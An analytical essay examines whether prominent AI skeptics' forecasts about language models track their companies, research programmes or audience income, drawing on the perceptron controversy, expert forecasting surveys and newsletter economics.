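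For most of that time, though, the doubts probably did LeCun little harm. Meta gave its Llama models away and earned its money from advertising. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, backed the work on world models. Landymore describes LeCun as free to pursue esoteric research without worrying about making a profitable product.

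LeCun's view came into conflict with Meta's strategy in 2025. That June, Meta moved its AI work into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, as part of what Cyprus Mail calls an intensifying push into language models. In an interview quoted by The Decoder, LeCun later said that the new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled" and that he was sure many people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, would like him to stop telling the world that language models were a dead end on the way to superintelligence. This is his own account, and it describes his colleagues' wishes rather than an order. He told Zuckerberg in November that he was leaving. He had held his view at Meta for about five years, mostly with the company's support and for some months against its strategy.

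LeCun rejected the suggestion that he should have kept quiet, saying he would not change his mind "because some dude thinks I'm wrong" and appealing to his integrity as a scientist. He told the VivaTech conference that he left Meta because it had pulled his research group into short-term work and was talking about restricting publication. He also argues that the other side has incentives to conform. According to French Tech Journal, he says the labs poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them can risk deviating.

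Yann LeCun's forecast has hardly changed since he acquired his company, AMI. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that, three weeks after the funding round, he told an audience that language models fool people into thinking the models are smart because they manipulate language well. He had been saying nearly the same thing since 2022. The optimistic half of his forecast also predates AMI. At Davos in January 2025, while still at Meta, he predicted that a new kind of AI architecture would displace the current one within three to five years. Since he began voicing these opinions years before the company existed, he is unlikely to have adopted them to suit it.

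### Gary Marcus and neurosymbolic AI

Marcus wants AI to be "neurosymbolic", meaning that it combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. One of his reasons comes from his 1998 experiment with binary numbers. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he argued that a mind needs three things that the neural networks of the time lacked. He summarizes them as variables, so that a rule such as $y = 3x + 2$ works for any $x$; structured representations, so that "horse rides astronaut" differs systematically from "astronaut rides horse"; and a way to keep track of individuals as well as kinds. He warned that a network without the last would overgeneralize, and he regards the false statements that language models make up as an example.

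Gary Marcus made the argument long before he had a company. He also questioned the new enthusiasm for deep learning in the *New Yorker* in November 2012. He co-founded his first startup, Geometric Intelligence, in 2015, according to the encyclopedia entry *Gary Marcus*. Uber bought it in December 2016, and he ran Uber's AI work until he left in March 2017. A month later, Joyner (2017), in *NYU's Gary Marcus is an Artificial Intelligence Contrarian*, found that he was not one of AI's biggest cheerleaders, though one might expect someone like him to be. He had recently made money from enthusiasm about AI and could probably have raised more, so his financial interest at that point favored optimism.

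Marcus started Robust.AI with Brooks in 2019, but it is harder to establish whether he now owns a competitor to the labs. MIT Technology Review's *Gary Marcus* calls him founder and chief executive of Robust.AI, while Stanford HAI's *Gary Marcus* gives him the same titles at Geometric.AI. Both profiles are undated, and a title does not show whether he still has shares.

Marcus has described his intellectual interest himself. In April, after the source code of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code leaked, he wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* about a file of 3,167 lines at its center, with 486 branch points and if-then rules nested twelve deep. He argued that this was classical symbolic AI, and that Claude Code was better because of it and "isn't better because of scaling". He called it all "massive vindication" for him, and added that the implications for where investors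 put their capital were "pretty massive".

Marcus can gain from AI's success if that success counts as neurosymbolic. Chollet agrees with him on the definition, writing that combining a language model with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic. Under that definition, almost every leading product qualifies, and a forecast that pure language models will fail applies to something hardly anyone sells. Marcus could then claim credit for an advance and still attribute every remaining failure to language models.

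Two tests help show how much of the improvement comes from the surrounding program and how much from the model. The first gives the same model a task with and without symbolic tools. Marcus cites such results from the launch of xAI's Grok 4, where tools considerably raised the score on a difficult exam. The second keeps the program fixed and changes the model. SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, does this by running every model inside the same minimal program of about 100 lines, and newer models have scored far higher than older ones. Tools clearly help, as Marcus says, but his claim that Claude Code owes its success to symbols rather than to better models looks wrong, although newer models are better partly for reasons other than size.

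When someone asked why he treated the labs' use of symbolic tools as a failure, Marcus (2026) replied on X that he instead saw it as vindication of thirty years of argument. His *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* praises a hybrid system that used almost a hundred times less energy than its rival, but notes that its designers had built it for one purpose and that the approach is "not a panacea". His academic paper with Belle, *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026), is a little bolder and calls hybrid systems the most promising path to AI that can both recognize patterns and reason robustly.

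His complaint about investors is the closest he comes to addressing his incentives. He could argue, with some force, that if he had wanted money, it was all in language models. But a cognitive scientist who had worked on symbols for thirty years could not have moved into language models and kept the same standing, so he never really had access to that money on equal terms.

### François Chollet and Rodney Brooks

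Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system picks up new skills, and that high scores on familiar tasks can come from practice alone. He designed the ARC test to measure that efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. He had already argued in 2017 that deep learning would need to be combined with program synthesis, in which the computer searches for a short program that fits the examples.

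When François Chollet criticized deep learning and introduced his ARC puzzles in 2019, he worked at Google and was best known for Keras, a popular tool for building deep learning systems, so his early stake was in the method he was criticizing. He left in late 2024 and founded Ndea with Mike Knoop to pursue program synthesis guided by deep learning. The two also run the ARC Prize, which rewards progress on the puzzles. Ndea gains if investors decide that language models need a rival or a partner. A stall would affect the ARC test in a more complicated way. People pay attention to it while models fail, but it probably got more attention than ever in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a version where GPT-4o had managed about 5%.

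Chollet called the o3 result a genuine breakthrough only weeks before he and Knoop announced Ndea. He could have protected the case for his startup by dwelling on the enormous cost of the computation. He did suggest that o3 worked by searching through something like programs written in ordinary language. That would make it an example of his own idea, so a rival's success could count as support for his theory, as it could for Marcus. Chollet has no widely known specific reply to the charge of self-interest, but his praise for o3 shows that he can change his verdicts on the labs' systems when their results change.

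Brooks has argued since the 1980s that intelligence grows out of sensing and moving in the world. His 1990 paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess* criticized symbolic AI, the tradition that Marcus wants to revive. Brooks co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Rethink Robotics, which closed in 2018. Despite their different approaches, he and Marcus also co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled carts for warehouses. The carts need no legs or humanlike hands, so when Brooks predicts that humanoid robots will not learn dexterity from video, he is also predicting that a competing kind of robot will disappoint its investors.

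His theory is older than all these companies, but his public doubts about language models date mainly from 2023, four years after he co-founded Robust.AI. He told the news site TechCrunch in 2024 that adding a language model to his warehouse robots would only slow them down, because they get their orders from the warehouse's software and nobody needs to chat with them. This is a technical argument that another robot maker could check, and it also helps sell his product.

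### What the order of events can settle

| | Research program | Early doubt about deep learning or language models | Company with a rival approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 2016 | 2020 | AMI Labs, founded after he left Meta |
| Marcus | 1998 | 2012 | Geometric Intelligence, 2015; Robust.AI, 2019 |
| Chollet | 2017 | 2017 | Ndea, announced in 2025 |
| Brooks | 1980s | 2023 | iRobot, 1990; Rethink Robotics, 2008; Robust.AI, 2019 |

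LeCun, Marcus and Chollet published their doubts before they founded their companies, which rules out the crudest accusation, that they invented those doubts to sell something. Brooks's doubts about language models came after his companies, but they follow from a theory that predates the companies.

The dates do much less to rule out an intellectual interest, because in all four cases the research program came before the doubt or along with it. LeCun was already committed to predictive learning when GPT-3 appeared. He may have seen GPT-3's flaws because he had thought so hard about an alternative, or he may have judged it harshly because he favored a different approach, and the order of events would be the same either way.

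Nor do the dates explain why a person keeps a view. A founder who has taken a billion dollars to prove that language models are a dead end would find it very awkward to announce in the second year that they aren't. He would have to tell his investors, and the people who left good jobs to join him. This pressure exists even if he formed the opinion with complete independence, and it bears on what he says from now on. LeCun's statements from 2020 to 2024 are for this reason better evidence than the same statements in 2026. (Whether a public prediction makes people slower to revise is the subject of a later section.)

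The dates best fit a selection effect, in which researchers doubt language models before they move to a rival approach. The Associated Press's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) begins with Louis Castricato, who was in his eighth year of studying language models when he started to feel that he was hitting a dead end. Someone who feels that way is more likely than his colleagues to leave for a rival approach, and investors who want a rival approach will look for people like him. Almost all founders of such companies will therefore sincerely doubt language models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a survey that includes the researchers who stayed.

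The founders' timelines also fit their stake better than general pessimism about AI would. LeCun expects a new architecture within a few years, and Chollet expects human-level AI by another route. Quoting them as evidence that AI will make little progress leaves out half of their forecast. Brooks, by contrast, expects slow progress in robotics generally. A company that already sells a working product depends less on rapid progress than one still looking for its first customer, and it may benefit if more ambitious competitors take a long time.

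### The perceptrons controversy

The best-known precedent is from the 1960s, when critics who favored symbolic AI attacked the perceptron, an early kind of neural network. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced it to the press in July 1958 with support from the US Navy's Office of Naval Research. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In a computer simulation, the perceptron had correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right of a field 97 times out of 100. Olazaran (1991) notes in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size.

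In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot do certain simple tasks efficiently, or at all. The smallest example is answering yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network adds the weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, of whichever inputs are on, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold $t$. To answer yes when either input is on alone, it needs $w_1$ and $w_2$ to each exceed $t$. To answer no when both inputs are off, it needs $t$ to be at least zero. But then $w_1 + w_2$ also exceeds $t$, so the network wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on.

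Everyone involved knew that a second layer solves this problem, but nobody had a good way to train such a network. Minsky and Papert offered only their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", without proof, and invited others to confirm or reject it.

Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted that "there was some hostility in the energy behind the research" he and Minsky did on neural networks. He wrote that they were driven partly by seeing funds and effort "dissipated" on misleading attempts to use networks in practical applications, though he insisted that they mainly wanted to understand which tasks suit which machines. The two sides competed for some of the same money. The Navy had paid for Rosenblatt's laboratory, and Communications of the ACM records that Minsky's early work at MIT also drew on the Office of Naval Research. The largest sums came from the Defense Department's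 research agency, ARPA, which favored symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI research for the Navy, told Olazaran that his office could offer \$40,000 or \$50,000 where ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or millions.

As with the modern critics, it is unclear whether Minsky's doubts or his commitment to a rival approach came first. He had worked on neural networks and given them up before he became their leading critic, so his doubts may have led him to symbolic AI rather than the reverse. Charles Rosen mentioned a less flattering guess to Olazaran, that Minsky was upset to see an upstart winning fame in a field he had abandoned, but Rosen ran a competing neural network project and had his own reasons to think so.

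Olazaran shows that research on neural networks began to decline before Minsky and Papert's book, which is usually blamed for stopping it for more than a decade. Rosen's project had lost its funding by 1966, and Denicoff recalled that Rosenblatt was failing to attract more money well before the book appeared. In a later paper, from 1996, Olazaran argued that the field came to read Minsky and Papert's proofs as a verdict on all neural networks because symbolic AI had by then acquired the funding and the authority. His method assumes that evidence alone never ends a scientific controversy, so he was always likely to explain this one by power. One of his own witnesses, Marshall Yovits, gave a simpler reason. Yovits had funded Rosenblatt at the Navy and admired him, but thought that a large machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time.

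By 1986 researchers had a practical way to train networks with several layers, and every large language model today is such a network. Minsky and Papert's intuitive judgement about such networks was wrong, though the theorems in *Perceptrons* are still true. The two men had the same stake in both, but mathematicians could check the theorems line by line, while readers had to take the judgement on trust. Many readers seem to have treated it as though it had been proved too. Even afterward, people could interpret the evidence to suit their preferences. Papert described a network that learned the two-input task after 2,232 rounds of training, and observed that a believer could celebrate that it had learned at all, while a doubter could point out how long it took.

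Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review that the critics had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for "the final structure". Engineers at the labs could say the same about LeCun's forecasts of the limits of text alone and Marcus's forecasts of the limits of a model without tools, since the labs no longer confine themselves to either. But the perceptron's critics had the field's richest funder on their side, so a mistaken judgement could help cut off funding for the work they doubted. If LeCun and Marcus are mistaken, the labs now have enough money to continue their work and demonstrate the mistake.

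## Do researchers' forecasts follow the approach they work on?

The founders of rival companies are few, and investors picked them partly for their doubts. Surveys cover hundreds or thousands of researchers, most of whom don't have a company, so survey data can better show whether the kind of AI people work on is linked to what they expect from it.

### Who were the 76 percent?

Skeptics can point to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional body for AI researchers. The survey, done for a report on the future of the field, had 475 respondents, and 76% of those who answered the question thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI 2025). This forecast is about the limits of current approaches, so a respondent could agree with it and still expect AGI soon from a newer method. The answers are also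 at least twenty months old.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* gives the figure as 76% of all 475 respondents. Probably fewer people answered the question, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. Nearly every percentage in the ethics chapter corresponds to a whole number of people out of 160, which suggests that about 160 answered that section. If the section on general intelligence drew a similar share, the 76% represents between 110 and 200 people.

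About two thirds of the 475 respondents gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19% gave a corporate research group. Around a fifth were students. Brooks, who doubts language models himself, was one of the 24 researchers on the panel that produced the report.

AAAI's published summaries don't break down responses by research approach, so readers can't tell what share of respondents worked on rivals to language models. The closest substitute is a question about symbolic AI. Of those who answered it, 61.8% estimated that symbolic techniques would need to make up at least half of the techniques behind human-level reasoning, and 24.8% put the share at three quarters or more. These answers measure what people believe rather than what they work on, but a sample with those beliefs was always likely to doubt scaling.

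However, only 23.7% of respondents thought a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning. The chapter's chairs, who have worked on such techniques, responded that the field may need to better communicate the techniques' importance and success. They may well be right, and they also have an intellectual interest in saying so.

The mix of respondents could greatly affect the result. Suppose 90% of people who work on rival approaches doubt scaling, and 50% of everyone else does. If 65% of the sample worked on rival approaches, the total would be the reported 76%. If only 20% did, it would be 58%. But if both groups doubt scaling equally, the mix makes no difference, and the published totals don't show whether the two groups differ.

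### Comparing employers

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a monthly panel since June 2025. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), covers forecasts from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Narayanan co-wrote the report, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on AI risk, helped pay for it.

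The questions covered measurable outcomes at specific dates. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of professions on each question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone.

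Murphy and colleagues treat 32 as close to what chance would give, and say this raises questions about the popular belief that economists are skeptical and AI company employees optimistic. Their reading is mostly fair. Chance would produce 32 or more only about 1% of the time if the comparisons were independent, but they overlap heavily, since a person who expects fast progress on one question tends to expect it on others. The comparisons could still have missed a modest real difference. With about 75 people in each of two groups, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if a randomly chosen member of one group would give the faster forecast at least about 63% of the time, where no difference would mean 50%. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons between professions have less statistical power.

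A more serious problem for this question is that the panel groups people by profession, so a computer scientist who trains language models is in the same group as one who writes logic solvers. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so even the industry group is a weak proxy for people whose pay depends on language models. The result is evidence against a large effect of working in industry, but the effect of research approach remains almost untested.

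The panel also includes about 60 "superforecasters", who earned the title through unusually accurate predictions, mostly in geopolitical tournaments. They are a useful comparison group because few of them have a method of building AI to defend. In the first three surveys, their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' on 69% of questions, while they predicted slower progress on 26% and faster progress on 4%. The experts may have expected slightly faster progress because of an interest shared by everyone in AI, or because they know the subject better.

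By spring 2026, superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts on some questions, reversing the previous order. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median AGI dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and superforecasters by 2028. A constant professional bias toward optimism would not produce this reversal.

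Groups that agree can still be wrong in the same way. Murphy and colleagues note that experts and superforecasters surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, both significantly underestimated how far AI would progress by 2025.

The panel's closest equivalent to a stall forecast is harder to use. Experts put 28%, on average, on a "slow" scenario in which AI in 2030 is only a little better than in 2025, but the question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. An expert who was certain of moderate progress but expected a tenth of her colleagues to misjudge it as slow should have answered 10% for slow. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argued that respondents had probably misread the question and recommended asking directly how likely each scenario is. The Institute changed its wording and maintained that its main findings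 stand.

### Comparing research communities

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the largest survey and comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023, they questioned people who had published the year before in six leading conferences and journals. They got 2,778 responses, from 15% of those they contacted. This is the survey whose two medians for human-level AI were 69 years apart.

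The closest the survey comes to a breakdown by research community is a comparison of publication venues. The 2022 edition covered only NeurIPS and ICML, the two big machine learning conferences. The 2023 edition added four more venues, including AAAI and IJCAI, where symbolic AI has traditionally been more prominent. Grace and colleagues found that people from the old and new venues held similar opinions. If symbolic researchers were far more pessimistic, the venues should have differed somewhat. But the other two additions, ICLR and JMLR, specialize in machine learning, and by 2022 AAAI and IJCAI were also publishing a lot of it, so the comparison could miss a large gap between approaches within each venue.

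Forecasts differed more clearly by geography. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected human-level machines significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. The gap in 2016 was 44 years. Research approach doesn't obviously explain a difference that large, which is a reason to be careful with any gap a survey finds between groups.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year in which the chance of human-level machines would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance by a given year. Respondents put human-level machines 17 years away when asked the first way and 34 years away when asked the second. A ten-year gap between subfields would be smaller than this 17-year difference from wording.

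Only 7.6% of respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Most had therefore probably never risked their reputation on a date, and their answers were anonymous, so they had little reason to slant them. They were less likely than famous skeptics to be biased by such incentives, but also less informed. Grace and colleagues also asked which area of AI each person had worked in longest and have put the anonymized data online, so someone else should be able to compare forecasts by subfield.

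In 2015, AI Impacts compared published predictions from different groups in *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. Researchers who worked on general intelligence expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. The gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of each group, and sixty or more between the least optimistic. In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT, the NLP Community Metasurvey asked specialists in language processing whether scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in their field. Only 17% agreed, although respondents guessed on average that 47% of their colleagues would. Of the 6,323 people in the target population, 327 took part. Many of them had spent years on linguistic methods that would lose value if scaling were enough, so their doubts matched their professional interests. They were also reporting what they had seen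 of fairly weak models.

### Belief can come before the approach

Of these comparisons, only the 2015 one shows a large gap between researchers who take different approaches, and that gap could arise without self-interest. People who expect general intelligence soon are more likely to choose to work on it than people who think it is a century away.

Suppose 100 students are choosing a research area. Half believe that language models will reach human-level intelligence, half doubt it, and 80% of each half choose the area that fits their view. The language model groups end up with 40 believers and 10 doubters, and the rival groups with 10 believers and 40 doubters. A survey would then find that 80% of language model researchers and 20% of their rivals expect language models to succeed, even though no grant or salary had changed anyone's opinion. It could find the same numbers if the students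 had chosen areas at random and many had gradually come to believe what suited their work.

If researchers are honest and act on their beliefs, their forecasts should correlate with the approaches they work on. A lack of correlation would be more surprising, because it would mean either that researchers choose their approaches for other reasons or that something had made their opinions converge again.

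A researcher's existing assumptions can also lead to both the choice of approach and the forecast. Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about AI's future come largely from nontechnical assumptions, such as whether intelligence is possible without a biological body and whether technologies keep improving at the same pace. A student who thinks that intelligence needs a body might go into robotics and predict that text models will disappoint, without either causing the other. They argue from the history of ideas, without survey data, but their view is consistent with how widely coworkers in the field disagree.

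Seniority raises the same difficulty. Murphy and colleagues note that in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers with fewer years in the field and fewer citations tended to expect human-level machines sooner. Senior researchers have more invested in older methods, which would give them an intellectual interest in doubt, but they have also seen more predictions fail.

### When a leading scientist dies

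Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied the deaths of star scientists in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), whose title comes from a remark usually attributed to the physicist Max Planck. They used deaths because researchers choose their approaches but not when the most powerful person in their field dies. From a list of nearly 13,000 elite life scientists, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They then compared the small subfields in which those scientists had worked with similar subfields whose stars were still alive.

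After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published much less in the subfield. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8.6% more than expected from comparison subfields. Much of the increase came from newcomers to the subfield, who drew on different earlier work. Their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used control over grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem mostly to have been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive. They were also less likely to enter a subfield that was close-knit or where the star's collaborators still held influential positions.

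This is good evidence that eminent scientists can affect which ideas a field explores, and that some valuable ideas go unexplored until those scientists are gone. The study doesn't show that the stars' forecasts were biased, because it uses counts of papers and citations and has no record of what the stars expected. A star could have judged correctly which approach was most promising and still discouraged newcomers by being formidable. The outsiders' success shows that they had something to add, but the star could still have been right about the main questions.

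Applying it to AI would also require deciding who the stars are. LeCun is one, and so are the researchers whose work made language models dominant. If eminent researchers keep rival ideas out, they could now be keeping out the skeptics' ideas.

### Following the same people over time

To separate belief from incentive, researchers would need a design like Azoulay's, with forecasts in place of papers. The most practical version would be to follow the same people before and after they change employer or approach, and compare them with colleagues who stay put. Suppose that over two years, academics who join language model companies bring forward their date for human-level AI by eight years, while those who stay at universities bring theirs forward by five. General news about AI would account for five of the eight years, and the move for at most the other three.

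Even those three years would need interpreting, because people often move when their views have already started to change, as Castricato's had after eight years on language models. Monthly forecasts would help, because a change before the move cannot result from the new salary, unless the person was already hoping for the job. A change afterward could reflect the new incentive or what the person learned from seeing unreleased models. Checking accuracy would help distinguish these, since the person's forecasts should improve if they had learned something but not if they had merely adopted their employer's hopes.

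The most informative cases would be researchers who changed approaches without choosing to. A company might close a laboratory, or reorganize it around language models as Meta did in 2025, and so change what its researchers work on. If someone had recorded their forecasts shortly before the change, asking them again a year later would come close to an experiment.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, although some of the data exist. Other researchers have matched respondents in later surveys to the answers they gave AI Impacts in 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is better suited, because it records each expert's affiliation on joining and pays for accurate forecasts on questions it can score, which makes slanting expensive. (It does less about motivated reasoning, since a person who sincerely believes a biased forecast expects to be paid for it.)

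The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. The published results don't separate out people who changed jobs, but they show roughly how little most people's views change in nine months, and so how large a change after a job move would have to be to stand out.

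The number of experts who change employers may limit what the panel can show. If one in ten of the 339 experts changes employer each year, and a third of those moves are between a university and an AI company, the panel will gain about 11 useful cases a year. The Institute has committed to at least three years of surveys, which would yield about 34 cases.

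## What do skeptics earn from books, talks and newsletters?

Most of the researchers who answered these surveys earn the same salary whatever they forecast. Writers who earn their living from subscriptions, book sales or speaking invitations depend more directly on an audience, which can stop paying when it dislikes what it reads. Of the eight skeptics, Zitron probably depends most on his audience. Marcus, Bender, Narayanan and Kapoor also sell books, but they built their reputations at universities.

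### Books, talks and podcasts

Publishers usually pay an author an advance, which she keeps even if the book sells poorly, and then pay royalties once those exceed the advance. A common royalty scale for US hardcovers is 10% of the cover price on the first 5,000 copies, 12.5% on the next 5,000 and 15% after that. On this scale, a \$30 book that sells 10,000 copies earns \$33,750 before the agent takes a share and any co-authors divide the rest. University presses published *AI Snake Oil* (2024) by Narayanan and Kapoor and *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) by Marcus, and such presses often pay less. Harper, a commercial publisher, published *The AI Con*. The amounts these authors received are not public.

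Unless a book sells very well, its author probably gains more from the standing it brings than from royalties. When Newton criticized him in 2024, Marcus complained in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that Newton had left out his six books and his testimony to the US Senate.

Speakers' bureaus advertise fees for well-known commentators, but a listed fee is an asking price. Someone listed at \$30,000 might give twenty talks a year at that rate, or one, or speak mostly at universities for free. The actual income of Marcus and the other skeptics from talks and any private consulting is unknown.

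Zitron hosts a podcast, *Better Offline*, for the broadcaster iHeartRadio. Tommy Craggs wrote in a Wired profile that it has reached the top 20 technology shows on Spotify (quoted in Roush, 2025, *The growing Ed Zitron media empire*). Podcast advertisers usually pay by the number of downloads, but a chart position doesn't reveal that number, and Zitron's terms with iHeartRadio are private.

### What a newsletter brings in

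Newsletter income is easier to estimate because writers advertise their prices and often their subscriber numbers. *The Man Calling Bullshit on the AI Boom* (Molloy, 2025) reports that Zitron's newsletter began with 300 readers and had more than 80,000 subscribers by October 2025. Most of the newsletter is free. A premium edition cost \$7 a month or \$70 a year in July 2025, according to a notice from Zitron that Bored Reading reproduces.

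It is unclear how many of Zitron's 80,000 subscribers pay, but other newsletters give a rough range. Garbage Day, which covers internet culture, has more than 100,000 subscribers, and Depth Perception's *Trash talk* reports that 5% to 10% of them pay. Newcomer, which covers startups, had about 75,000 free subscribers and 2,000 paying ones in early 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading*, so under 3% paid. If Zitron's share were in this range, his premium edition would bring in about \$150,000 to \$560,000 a year before costs.

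Estimates like this can be badly wrong. Press Gazette could establish only from public information that The Ankler, an entertainment newsletter, earned at least £120,000 a year, but its chief executive had said that it booked seven figures in the first two months of 2024. Much of its income came from sponsors, which estimates based on subscriber counts leave out.

Marcus also accepts paid subscriptions, through the newsletter platform Substack. His income from them is unknown.

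### Zitron's two businesses

Zitron also runs EZPR, a public relations firm. Longreads describes his clients as mostly technology companies, including some in AI. It quotes the Wired profile, in which Craggs writes that Zitron makes part of his living trying to win attention for AI companies, a fact he doesn't hide but rarely discusses.

Zitron's writing and his publicity business give him opposite interests. Readers pay him to attack the AI industry, and some clients pay him to promote their part of it. An AI company might well hesitate to hire a publicist who has written of generative AI, "I do not think this is a real industry".

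Zitron's subscription income depends on what he writes this month, while his firm's income depends mostly on whether technology companies have money to spend on publicity, which his columns can hardly change. The firm therefore gives him a good reason to hope that the industry survives but only a weak reason to predict that it will, so the two interests don't simply cancel out.

It is also not obvious that Zitron would profit from a crash. In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble* (2025), he says that he does nothing for clicks and has no stocks or short positions (bets that a share price will fall). A crash would vindicate him and probably increase his book sales, but it would also leave his clients poorer, and readers might lose interest in the bubble once it had burst. The newsletter may earn the most from a boom that lasts for years and keeps making people angry.

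The balance between Zitron's businesses seems to have shifted toward writing. By 2026 he was calling the newsletter and podcast his business. Multitude's *Ed Zitron is Pissed Off About Big Tech* also lists his book, *Why Everything Stopped Working*, with Penguin Random House for late 2026.

Whether the two kinds of work conflict depends on the client. A publicist could promote a small company whose software reads X-rays and predict that OpenAI will run out of money without contradicting himself. But readers would want to know if he made the same prediction while promoting a direct competitor of OpenAI.

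### Audience capture

Audience capture occurs when paying readers come to determine what a writer can say. People subscribe because they like a writer's view, and those who dislike it leave. The remaining readers therefore agree with one another more, and any departure from the view offends a larger share of them. The writer mostly hears from these readers, and may hide his doubts or gradually lose them.

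In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu quotes a comment by the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who says that a provocative stance wins attention, which encourages a more provocative stance, until the opinion becomes "an identity, a personal brand". Zalewski gives Zitron's blog as an example. Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who says that pretending nobody knows how people use AI eventually becomes "just lying to your audience".

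Zitron denies that he is performing. In a Reddit comment that Luu reproduces, he complains about people who think he is "getting mad as a bit" and says he knows why he believes what he believes. Neither Zalewski nor Piper offers evidence about Zitron's private beliefs, and a sincere writer with the same opinions would attract the same readers.

Research on social media provides better evidence. William Brady, Killian McLoughlin and colleagues followed 7,331 Twitter users in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). Users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. The researchers found the same effect in experiments where they controlled the feedback, so feedback probably causes some of the change. But users in politically extreme networks, who expressed the most outrage, responded less to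 feedback. A commentator with a settled audience may similarly need little further encouragement to continue.

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro studied paying readers more directly in *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010). They measured how closely the language of US newspapers resembled that of Republican or Democratic members of Congress, and found that readers' political preferences explained roughly 20% of the variation, far more than the identity of the newspaper's owner did. But newspapers could cater to readers by hiring people who already agreed with them, so this is evidence that audiences shape what publications print rather than what any one journalist believes.

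These studies suggest that audience capture is a plausible risk for anyone who sells commentary, but they measure outrage and political language, and forecasts about AI may not change in the same way. A direct test would check how writers' forecasts change after they introduce a paid edition, compared with the forecasts of similar writers who don't charge.

Some behavior by skeptics doesn't fit a strong version of the theory. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor dropped their newsletter's memorable and successful name, "AI Snake Oil", and renamed it "AI as Normal Technology". The new name suited the book they were planning, but it is much less appealing to readers who want to hear that AI is a fraud. Luu, who is otherwise scathing about Zitron's record, notes that Zitron admitted in mid-2026 that the models had improved to a limited extent.

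Newton has argued that newsletters distort a writer's judgment less than social media does. In a passage carried by Nieman Lab, he says that every story on Twitter competes with every other, while his readers will open his email whatever the subject. This is a fair point about headlines, but a newsletter writer can still face pressure from readers who would accept only one conclusion.

### An illustration: losing a tenth of subscribers

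Suppose a skeptical writer's newsletter has 80,000 subscribers, and 4,000 of them pay \$70 a year, which brings in \$280,000. He then decides that he was wrong and that AI will keep improving quickly. When he tells his readers, a tenth of the paying subscribers cancel.

His revenue falls by \$28,000, to \$252,000. If he spends \$100,000 a year on an editor and other fixed costs, his profit falls from \$180,000 to \$152,000, about 16%.

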